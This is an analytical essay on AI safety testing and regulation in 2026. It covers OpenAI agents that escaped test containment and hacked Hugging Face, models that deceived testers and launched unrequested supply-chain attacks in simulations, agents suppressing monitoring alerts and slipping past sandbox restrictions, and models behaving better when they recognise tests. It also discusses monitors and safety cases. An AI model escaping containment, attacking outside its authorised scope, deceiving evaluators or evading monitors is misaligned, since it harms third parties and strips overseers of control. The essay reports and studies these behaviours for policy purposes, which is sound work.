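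A release test on the protected version could easily have missed the danger. A test on the unprotected version would have found it quickly but, if the containment was poor, let it escape. Testers can avoid this choice by testing the unprotected model inside much stronger containment, with people or programs watching what it does.

Before July, OpenAI was already using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents that its staff used, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. In June, METR had given the partial reassurance that monitoring would probably catch anything worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating. That reassurance depended on the monitoring being on. A month later, Sol was taking part in something much worse where the monitors were not running.

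OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote down what they were doing in plain terms. But OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot that kind of behaviour, so the system ought to catch this incident, and it is harder to predict how well it would detect the next one.

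No outsider has checked the claim either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyze only events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and June and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. Greenblatt adds that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. They took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, far more than outside testers usually see. They could therefore say with some authority how the agents behaved, but the public has mostly OpenAI's word on why it failed to stop them.

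According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active in an incident, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so six days was not enough for one.

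OpenAI's new rules are more specific than most of what legislators have written. The company now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it checked the new safeguards on smaller ones. An auditor can check whether the company follows such rules, and they protect outsiders even when nobody knows how a model will do on a test. OpenAI set these rules itself, though, and can relax them.

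### The release that tests stopped

In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model acted deceptively and went beyond the scope the company had authorised. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report, and ITPro wrote that OpenAI itself said the agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

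This is the best evidence in 2026 for the defenders of testing. The company tested a nearly finished product, found bad behaviour, and did not release the product to customers. The case also avoids the problem with clean results, because nobody had to infer safety from the absence of danger. Deception in a test shows that the model can deceive, at least under those conditions. The finding is more worrying because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

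It also weakens the suspicion that companies test mainly for show. OpenAI must have lost money and some standing against its rivals by shelving a flagship model a few weeks before its launch. A company that wanted only a reassuring paragraph for its report could have narrowed the tests, or called the results a known limitation and released the model with a warning.

It is risky to generalize from this one case. OpenAI shelved the model two months after the Hugging Face breach, while officials and journalists were watching it closely, and it might have decided differently under less scrutiny. Outsiders also don't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved, so they can't tell whether OpenAI held it to a strict standard or whether the model was so unreliable that it would have been a bad product anyway. Because an agent that ignores its instructions is hard to sell, safety and commercial interest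 both favored shelving the model. The decision would be harder for a model that customers would love but that misbehaves once in ten thousand tasks.

Cancelling a release does not remove the model. The company can still use it internally, under the same rules as before. Internal Model 1 did its damage without ever having a release date.

### GPT-6 Astra and the 29.2%

OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, less than a month earlier, and its test results were not reassuring either. The UK institute tested a pre-release version in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and gave it a task with a defined set of targets. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that tampers with software other people install) against targets outside that set without being asked, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6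 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

The newer model, Astra, was more than four times as likely to do this as the older one, Sol. Both rates are high by the standards of safety testing, but a small test could easily miss Sol's attacks. With ten runs, a tester has a 97% chance of seeing at least one attack from Astra. Sol attacked once in every 16 attempts, so the same test has only about a 48% chance of seeing one.

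The figures may overstate the danger, because Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated. This would have been more reassuring before July. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that the hacking abilities seen in the institute's simulations "do apply in real-world settings". The remark was about ability, so it doesn't settle whether Astra would attack real targets as readily as simulated ones. But OpenAI's agents had by then done something similar to a real company, some of them after writing that it was probably unauthorised.

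OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, with limits. Only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The rollout began on 3 September with selected organisations, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users soon afterwards.

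These limits are a sensible answer to misuse, because they help stop a customer from using the model to break into a bank. They are less suited to what the institute found, which was a model attacking targets nobody had asked it to attack. A filter may still catch such an attack, since it can check the model's actions as well as the user's intent, and OpenAI's hundredfold figure suggests that ordinary product settings suppress much of this behaviour. But that figure came mainly from a different model on a different test.

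OpenAI made different decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, though testers had found both models going beyond their authorised scope. There may be good reasons for the difference. The institute had switched off the filters that customers would have, the targets were simulated, and the tests of the later model had also found deception. But outsiders have no rule that would have told them in advance which result would stop a release. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers what a model can do in an attack, but not how often a model may start one on its own.

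The tests worked in that the company and the government both learned something alarming about Astra before millions of people had it. Nobody who read the results could have had false confidence in the model, but people who knew only that a government institute had tested it before release might well have.

### What the law required

OpenAI itself chose to run ExploitGym without its usual filters, and then to lock away Internal Model 1, limit Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. No regulator made these decisions, and no law spelled them out. The British institute has no power to stop an American company from releasing a model. The White House's testing scheme is voluntary, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials pressured OpenAI in private.

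European law came closest to a general duty to act on test results. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company should not go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable, but the company itself sets the criteria for what is unacceptable. The Commission could enforce the underlying duties only from 2 August, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face but before OpenAI decided what to do with either Astra model.

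California's SB 53 works in a similar way. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that a developer's published framework has to cover its internal use of frontier models and the security of unreleased model weights. If OpenAI's framework had committed it to hold back a model that deceives its testers, releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would have broken California law, but if the framework didn't address this, the release would have been lawful under SB 53.

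SB 53 is even less help with the breach itself, because its reporting rule for loss of control requires a death or injury, and no account of the Hugging Face attack mentions either. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not have to report the attack, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, to the state. The company disclosed it publicly five days after the victim did.

### California's suit

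California relied on older laws when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its civil code on nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims based on these laws.

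The unfair competition claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests its models. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If Bonta can prove this, people had false confidence that the testing itself was safe to carry out, because the company had told them so. Critics usually worry about a different kind of false confidence, in which people read too much into a clean result.

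The second claim is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community or many people. According to IBTimes UK, the state thinks careless testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society.

Bonta's office says the July attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, so some may be minor. Others were apparently more serious, since the complaint mentions a foreign government's databases that held sensitive health information. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

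The count of 80 matters for the argument about testing laws even if most of the cases were trivial. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, and the figure became public only with the suit. A law requiring large developers to count and report every escape from a test would have produced the figure without a subpoena.

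OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to target his company alone for a problem that all the major AI laboratories had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the company's effort to understand the problem openly. The first point has some truth, since Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations. But it could weaken OpenAI's defence, because the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", and a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

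The openness argument is better. OpenAI published a long technical report, let outsiders read the agents' reasoning and described its own mistakes in more detail than any law required, and some of that material probably helped the state write its complaint. If a company that reveals more gets sued more, its rivals may decide to reveal less. A court could take this into account when it sets penalties, and a legislature could make disclosure compulsory so that no company gains by staying quiet.

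The two sides also disagree about when OpenAI knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's published account is that its own security alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. In either account, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing to another business for more than a week after they started.

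The fines are unlikely to matter much. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two companies it is suing. If a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI's statements misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order to change how the company works. Such an order could require monitoring during tests, which no American law now requires.

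No court has ruled on any of this, and the suit may take years. Unlike most legal responses to AI, its nuisance claim does not depend on what any test found. A judge would look at how OpenAI ran its tests and whom it put at risk, and could hold the company responsible even if every model tested later proved safe enough to release.

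## Who must prove what, and whether testing is a first step

To win its case, California must show that OpenAI did something wrong. Most rules on AI testing put regulators in a similar position. A developer may release a model unless someone else shows it is dangerous, so when the evidence is unclear, the developer goes ahead.

*Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay from when METR was called ARC Evals, argues that developers should have to show that their models are safe. It responded to people who thought companies should be free to deploy a model if ARC Evals couldn't find anything wrong with it. The essay argues that releasing an unsafe model could permanently destroy or disempower humanity, while waiting too long would only delay the benefits by a few years or decades. Evaluators may never have tests that catch every danger, especially in a model with a motive to hide what it can do.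 Developers also have more money, expertise and access than outside auditors, so they are better placed to produce the evidence.

The essay's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes drug companies do the research and wait for approval before they sell a drug. It doesn't claim that a similar regime for AI is likely. It acknowledges that some sensible people expect AI's failures to be gradual and easy to notice, but describes relying on this as extremely risky.

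The biggest obstacle, mentioned in a footnote, is that nobody could say concretely what evidence would show beyond a reasonable doubt that a model is safe. One candidate is a nearly complete understanding of how the model makes its decisions. The essay says society should err on the side of caution until developers have evidence like that. Taken literally, this would stop work on the strongest models, as Barnett and Thiergart's rule would.

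A burden of proof determines only who must provide the evidence, so legislators also have to decide how much evidence is enough. If a developer can meet its burden of proving a model safe by running a short benchmark, the burden is only nominal.

### How much depends on the starting assumption

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as the results of safety tests often are. Kaur gives a formula that shows how much then depends on what a regulator believed before the test. A clean result justifies release only if it multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by τ or less, where

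τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O₀ is the odds, before any testing, that the model is unsafe.

Suppose two regulators both set L at 100. The cautious one starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and, as before, needs a clean result to cut those odds by a factor of 100. The trusting one starts by assuming a 1% chance that the model is unsafe, so τ is 0.99 and almost any clean result is enough. If an unsafe model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model on 0.05%, the cautious regulator needs 9,204 prompts without a failure, and the trusting one needs about 20.

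Both have done the arithmetic correctly. A law that permits release unless somebody proves a danger applies roughly the trusting regulator's assumption to every model. For a chatbot that struggles with school biology, a 1% chance of serious danger would be a high estimate. That estimate is much harder to defend for a model whose developer says it cannot rule out a Critical ability to attack computer networks. The case for shifting the burden of proof is therefore strongest for a few frontier models, and a legislature could shift it for those alone.

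### The case against evaluators

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, think that evaluators have done harm. They argue that tests make a difference only if a law forces companies to act on the results, and that such laws hardly exist. In their view, evaluation has absorbed money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for such laws. They also criticise evaluators for accepting that companies may carry on until an outsider finds a danger in a particular model, although evaluators admit they can't establish that a model is safe. Their final objection is that evaluators depend on the companies for access, and share staff and friends with them.

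The last charge is largely fair, as METR's disclosures show. The claim that evaluators moved the burden of proof off developers is weaker. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, people may generally do whatever the law does not forbid, so AI companies never had a legal burden that evaluators could remove. Evaluators may still have made this default look more reasonable. Campaigners say people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that the matter isn't urgent, but they offer only their own impressions as evidence.

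Defenders reply that laws already exist and that evaluators helped pass some of them. They cite the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and laws in Texas and South Korea. This answers only part of the criticism, because the campaigners want laws that require outside audits and make companies act on bad results. The EU's rules come closest, though they let companies set their own level of acceptable risk. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but won't require them before a model is released.

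Defenders also say that lawmakers need working tests before they can require them. If competent evaluators already exist, a legislature only has to make their work compulsory. If not, it must create an agency and trust it to invent the methods, which takes more political support. The argument is plausible, though one supporter of the FRONTIER Act treated the lack of tests as a reason to license private verifiers.

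### Has an outside test ever stopped a model?

The campaigners also claim that no company has ever had to block, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. This is the easiest of their claims to check, and the record mostly supports it.

The closest case to an exception before 2026 was Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research tested an early version and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said that further training had largely fixed the problem, and it released a later version in May 2025. Apollo's findings may have influenced Anthropic, but the company was not obliged to act on them.

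In 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The British institute's alarming results for GPT-6 Astra did not prevent its release, and it isn't clear whether they influenced the limits OpenAI placed on it.

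If Rep. Ted Lieu's office has described it correctly, the strongest counterexample is the Commerce Department's use of export law to stop two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of what they could do. But it is not clear that an outside evaluator's finding prompted the decision, and no testing law required it.

So no well-known case contradicts the claim in its narrow form, but OpenAI's own tests did stop a release. The campaigners' evidence also fits two remedies. If tests find real dangers but nobody has to act on them, a legislature could abandon evaluation as a strategy or give evaluators' findings legal force.

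### How drug law grew

Defenders of testing point out that American drug law also began weak and grew stronger in steps, mainly in 1906, 1938 and 1962.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines and made companies declare certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. A company did not have to test a drug or get approval before selling it. If officials objected, they had to prove an offence in court. The law resulted from years of campaigning rather than a single disaster. The campaigners included Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, and journalists who exposed quack medicines and filthy meat-packing plants.

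The act soon led to the kind of false confidence that critics of AI testing fear. Companies printed on their labels that they guaranteed the product under the Food and Drugs Act, and many buyers wrongly thought this meant that the government had approved it. Within about a decade, officials moved to abolish the phrase for that reason. The EU's Code of Practice carries the same risk.

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's taste, look and smell but not its toxicity, and the law didn't require a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Officials could seize the stock as mislabelled only because the company had called it an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol when it didn't.

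A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. By the time it passed in 1938, it required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could sell the drug. The American AI Security Act proposes the same kind of default for AI models.

That deadline almost let thalidomide onto the American market. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative, already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

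Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill, which grew out of his hearings on high prices, was losing strength in Congress until newspaper reports about Kelsey revived it that summer. Congress passed the new law in October. Companies now had to show that a drug was safe and, through well-controlled studies, that it worked. They also had to wait for the FDA to approve it, and could no longer sell it just because the agency had not objected.

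Disasters won the votes for the 1938 and 1962 laws, but reformers had already written the bills. The earlier rules also mattered, because without the 1938 law Kelsey would have had no application to hold up. This is good evidence that a weak rule can build the institution a stronger one needs, but poor evidence that a weak rule leads to a stronger one by itself. The 1906 law stood for 32 years, and reformers failed for five years to replace it, until people died. Perhaps the weak law even delayed the better one by letting legislators feel they had dealt with the problem.

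The drug precedent is worrying for anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe could be permanent, because lawmakers could not learn from such a catastrophe. Defenders of testing would answer that they hope to go through the same steps much faster. Some evidence suggests that a test can alarm people as an accident does. President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing after Anthropic's Mythos preview found thousands of software flaws, and before any publicly known disaster. But the order made nothing compulsory, and most of the stronger federal proposals came after the Hugging Face breach.

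### Crash tests and clinical trials

Even a well-designed sequence of laws would not help much if AI tests can't do what drug trials do. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), a paper by computer scientists and legal scholars at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, criticises regulators for treating AI benchmarks like crash tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers know which factors matter, such as the car's speed and construction. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a language model misbehave, so a model that scores well on one set of prompts may do badly on another. The paper warns that rules based on benchmarks risk "conferring false assurance".

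They tested this with AIRBench, a set of 5,694 harmful requests based on regulations and company policies. They took 160 test cases and wrote each one in 20 ways, changing details such as punctuation and capital letters but keeping the meaning. They gave these to 11 language models and used another model to judge whether each of the 35,200 answers was a refusal. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B by as much as 20%. Another model refused a request about suicide under one wording and answered it under another.

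The result is a strong reason not to trust a benchmark that uses a single wording. It is weaker evidence against testing in general, because Stanovsky and colleagues found the weakness by running a larger and better test. All 11 models were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and developers of bigger models may train them to be more consistent. Still, testing 20 wordings doesn't limit how badly a model could do on the twenty-first.

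The crash-test comparison works better for tests of what models can do than for tests of whether they refuse requests. Rule-out tests rely on ordering tasks from easy to hard, much as crashes can be ordered by speed. Requests can't be ordered this way, because a rude request might succeed where a polite one fails, and nobody can say beforehand which wording will be the most severe test.

Stanovsky and colleagues would have regulators decide which uses of AI are risky instead of which models are safe. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need a human to oversee the system, and auditors would check its real decisions after release. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising text, would only need warnings, like the labels on hazardous household products. This approach doesn't rely on a clean test result, but it brings back the problem that Anderljung and colleagues raised in 2023, that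 rules for particular uses miss a general-purpose model with a danger nobody suspects. For example, no customer was using the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Medicine offers a different answer. According to Kaur, early drug approvals treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine kept using trials but came to accept that a trial supports a claim in proportion to its power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The change took longer than this short account suggests, since the United States did not broadly require public registration of trials until 2007.

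Kaur applies the principle by ranking the claims a developer may make according to the evidence for them. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench. If an unsafe model would cause the harm in question on 1% of prompts, the developer may claim that the result cut the odds of danger about tenfold. If an unsafe model would cause it only once in 10,000 prompts, the developer may claim only that the failure rate is probably below one in 174. Kaur thinks the developer should then state that limit instead of reporting that it observed no harmful outputs. Regulators could require this now, because developers already have the numbers.

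Medicine also accepts indirect evidence only if it predicts the outcome that matters. Tumour shrinkage is evidence that a drug will help patients live longer only if shrinkage predicts survival in those patients. Similarly, a model's refusal of benchmark prompts is evidence of safety only if it predicts that the model will refuse real attackers. Kaur agrees with Stanovsky and colleagues on this point. The match between tests and real use can matter greatly in medicine too. Thalidomide did its damage in early pregnancy, and its makers had not properly studied its effects at that stage.

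The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks rather than requiring companies to prove that it is harmless. It also keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval, partly because a trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a reaction that affects one in 10,000. Companies can therefore meet the burden of proof. A law that required AI developers to show an acceptable balance of benefit and risk for a stated use would be closer to drug law than one that required them to show safety. But a dangerous AI model can harm people who never agreed to use it, while a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it.

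### Do tests reassure anyone?

The central premise of the critics' argument about false confidence is that testing makes people trust models more. Nobody on either side of the dispute seems to have measured whether it does.

There is good evidence that people want tests, including the Carnegie survey of Californians. According to Jefferson Public Radio, nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement in favor of independent AI evaluations, and more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have asked for standards for the evaluators in a signed letter. But wanting tests doesn't mean trusting a model that passes them, since someone may want tests because they don't trust the models at all.

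Lawmakers sometimes expect a lot from evaluation. Jerry McNerney, the California senator behind SB 813, said at the launch of a new evaluation group that it would put companies on notice, and that people who understand the technology would hold them accountable "so that they create safe products". He may be right that scrutiny will make companies more careful, but he did not say that a model is safe once it has passed an evaluation.

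Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, is in charge of one of the longest-running government testing programmes. He said in September 2026 that "testing is good but clearly insufficient" and that countries have to build up their defences, according to Stan's *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (2026). He added that the UK had been testing models for three years and that no country was better placed to do it. He was speaking two months after the Hugging Face breach, when it would have been hard to call testing sufficient, and one minister's view is little evidence of what the public thinks. But it does show that a government can run tests without being falsely reassured by them.

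*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for red-teaming, which has raised concerns that it is sometimes more of a performance than a way to reduce risk. These concerns are about companies' intentions, and testing done for show can fail to convince people.

Researchers could measure the effect fairly cheaply. A group of people, or of legislators' staff, would read a description of a new model, and a random half would also be told that independent testers found no evidence of danger. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model is dangerous. By Kaur's arithmetic, if an unsafe model misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts, a clean run on AdvBench should lower a careful reader's estimate only from 50% to about 44%. If readers' estimates fell to 20% instead, the difference would measure their false confidence. A third group could read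 the same result with its limits stated, to test whether disclaimers like those in the EU's Code and SB 813 work.

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the premise is a reasonable guess. The history of drug labels gives it some support, as does the assumption most people would make on hearing that the NSA had tested a model for a month.

### What a safety case adds

Many people on both sides think the next step should be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of these structured arguments to safety-critical industries. A test report lists what testers tried and what happened. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to state a claim, explain why the evidence supports it, and expose each step to criticism.

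OpenAI proposed something similar after the Hugging Face breach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

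OpenAI's guidelines rely on three protections, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should train models not to misbehave, for instance by never rewarding cheating. They should contain agents in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers. They should also monitor agents closely enough to stop them before they do harm.

A short example shows how a safety case might combine these protections. Suppose a developer plans a million training episodes and claims that it should expect fewer than one escape that nobody notices in time. For that to happen, an agent has to try to get out, the sandbox has to fail, and the monitor has to miss the escape. The developer has a clean result for each:

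- In 3,000 test episodes, no agent tried to get out. By the rule of three, agents try in fewer than 0.1% of episodes.
- Red-teamers made 300 independent attempts to break out of the sandbox, and all of them failed. The sandbox fails in fewer than 1% of attempts.
- The developer planted 300 simulated escapes in the logs, and the monitor caught them all. It misses fewer than 1%.

Multiplying the limits gives one unnoticed escape in ten million episodes, or an expected 0.1 escapes in the planned million. The product is only a rough guide because each limit could be too low, but the claim seems to hold by a wide margin.

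The multiplication works only if the limits hold during real training and the three protections fail independently. If agents recognised the 3,000 test episodes as tests, those episodes are no evidence of how often they would try to escape at other times. If an agent skilled enough to leave the sandbox can also switch off the monitor, the monitor's good record does not help. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI has reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

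| What reviewers assume | Agent tries | Sandbox fails | Monitor misses it | Unnoticed escapes not ruled out, per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three limits hold, and the protections fail independently | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Agents behave well only in tests they recognise | 100% | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Agents that get out can also disable the monitor | 100% | 1% | 100% | 10,000 |

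*Illustrative figures. The last column is the most that the evidence allows, not a forecast.*

The test results are the same in every row, and only the assumptions behind them change. Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to publish those assumptions. A safety case built only on clean results has all the weaknesses of those results, and the multiplication can make its conclusion look much stronger than any of the evidence. But unlike a test report, a safety case includes the multiplication, so a reviewer can see where to object.

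More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, every test shows that same strategy, so even many tests together provide limited evidence. Kaur also suggests a general check, under which a safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded what all its evidence could support. Kaur has not worked out the mathematics, however, and is unsure whether the check would suit real safety cases, which mix numbers with judgement.

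A developer can strengthen the case with other kinds of evidence. People designed the sandbox, so engineers can inspect its design and reason about cases they haven't tried, as Dijkstra wanted programmers to do. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It uses several layers of isolation and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its guidelines also call for tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds at which training must stop. The tracking would help reviewers decide which row of the table to believe.

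Even a well-designed sandbox can fail. In September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its controls, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. A reviewer should probably ask for evidence of what happens if a protection fails, as well as evidence that it won't. For example, OpenAI's guidelines say a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

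### Who judges the case

A burden of proof means little if the party that carries it also decides whether it has met it. OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the training run. In their performance reviews, managers would answer for the safety case and any incident. These are good internal controls, since one worried executive could stop a run. But all the reviewers work for the company, and stopping a run would hurt each of them to some degree.

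The guidelines also cover only training. By November, OpenAI said it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to customers, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could oversee the decisions. An outside regulator would still have to rely on the company's own account of the result.

On 30 November OpenAI publicly accepted much of the burden-of-proof argument. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The same day, Amodei (2026) set out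 principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams, his proposals include mandatory safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models.

The heads of two leading laboratories now say that developers should show something before they go ahead, which is close to what *Shifting the burden of proof* asked for. They have commercial reasons too. OpenAI says that pausing its training in September hurt it competitively, and common rules would impose the same delays on its rivals. That does not make the proposal wrong, since drug companies also benefit when regulators keep out competitors who skip trials.

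The practical difficulty is deciding when a developer has to prove anything. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

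If a company chose the measure and calculated its own score, it would largely decide when it had to prove its safeguards were good enough. The amount of computing used in training is a cruder guide to danger, but the EU already uses it as a trigger, and a regulator can check it against a developer's electricity and chip records.
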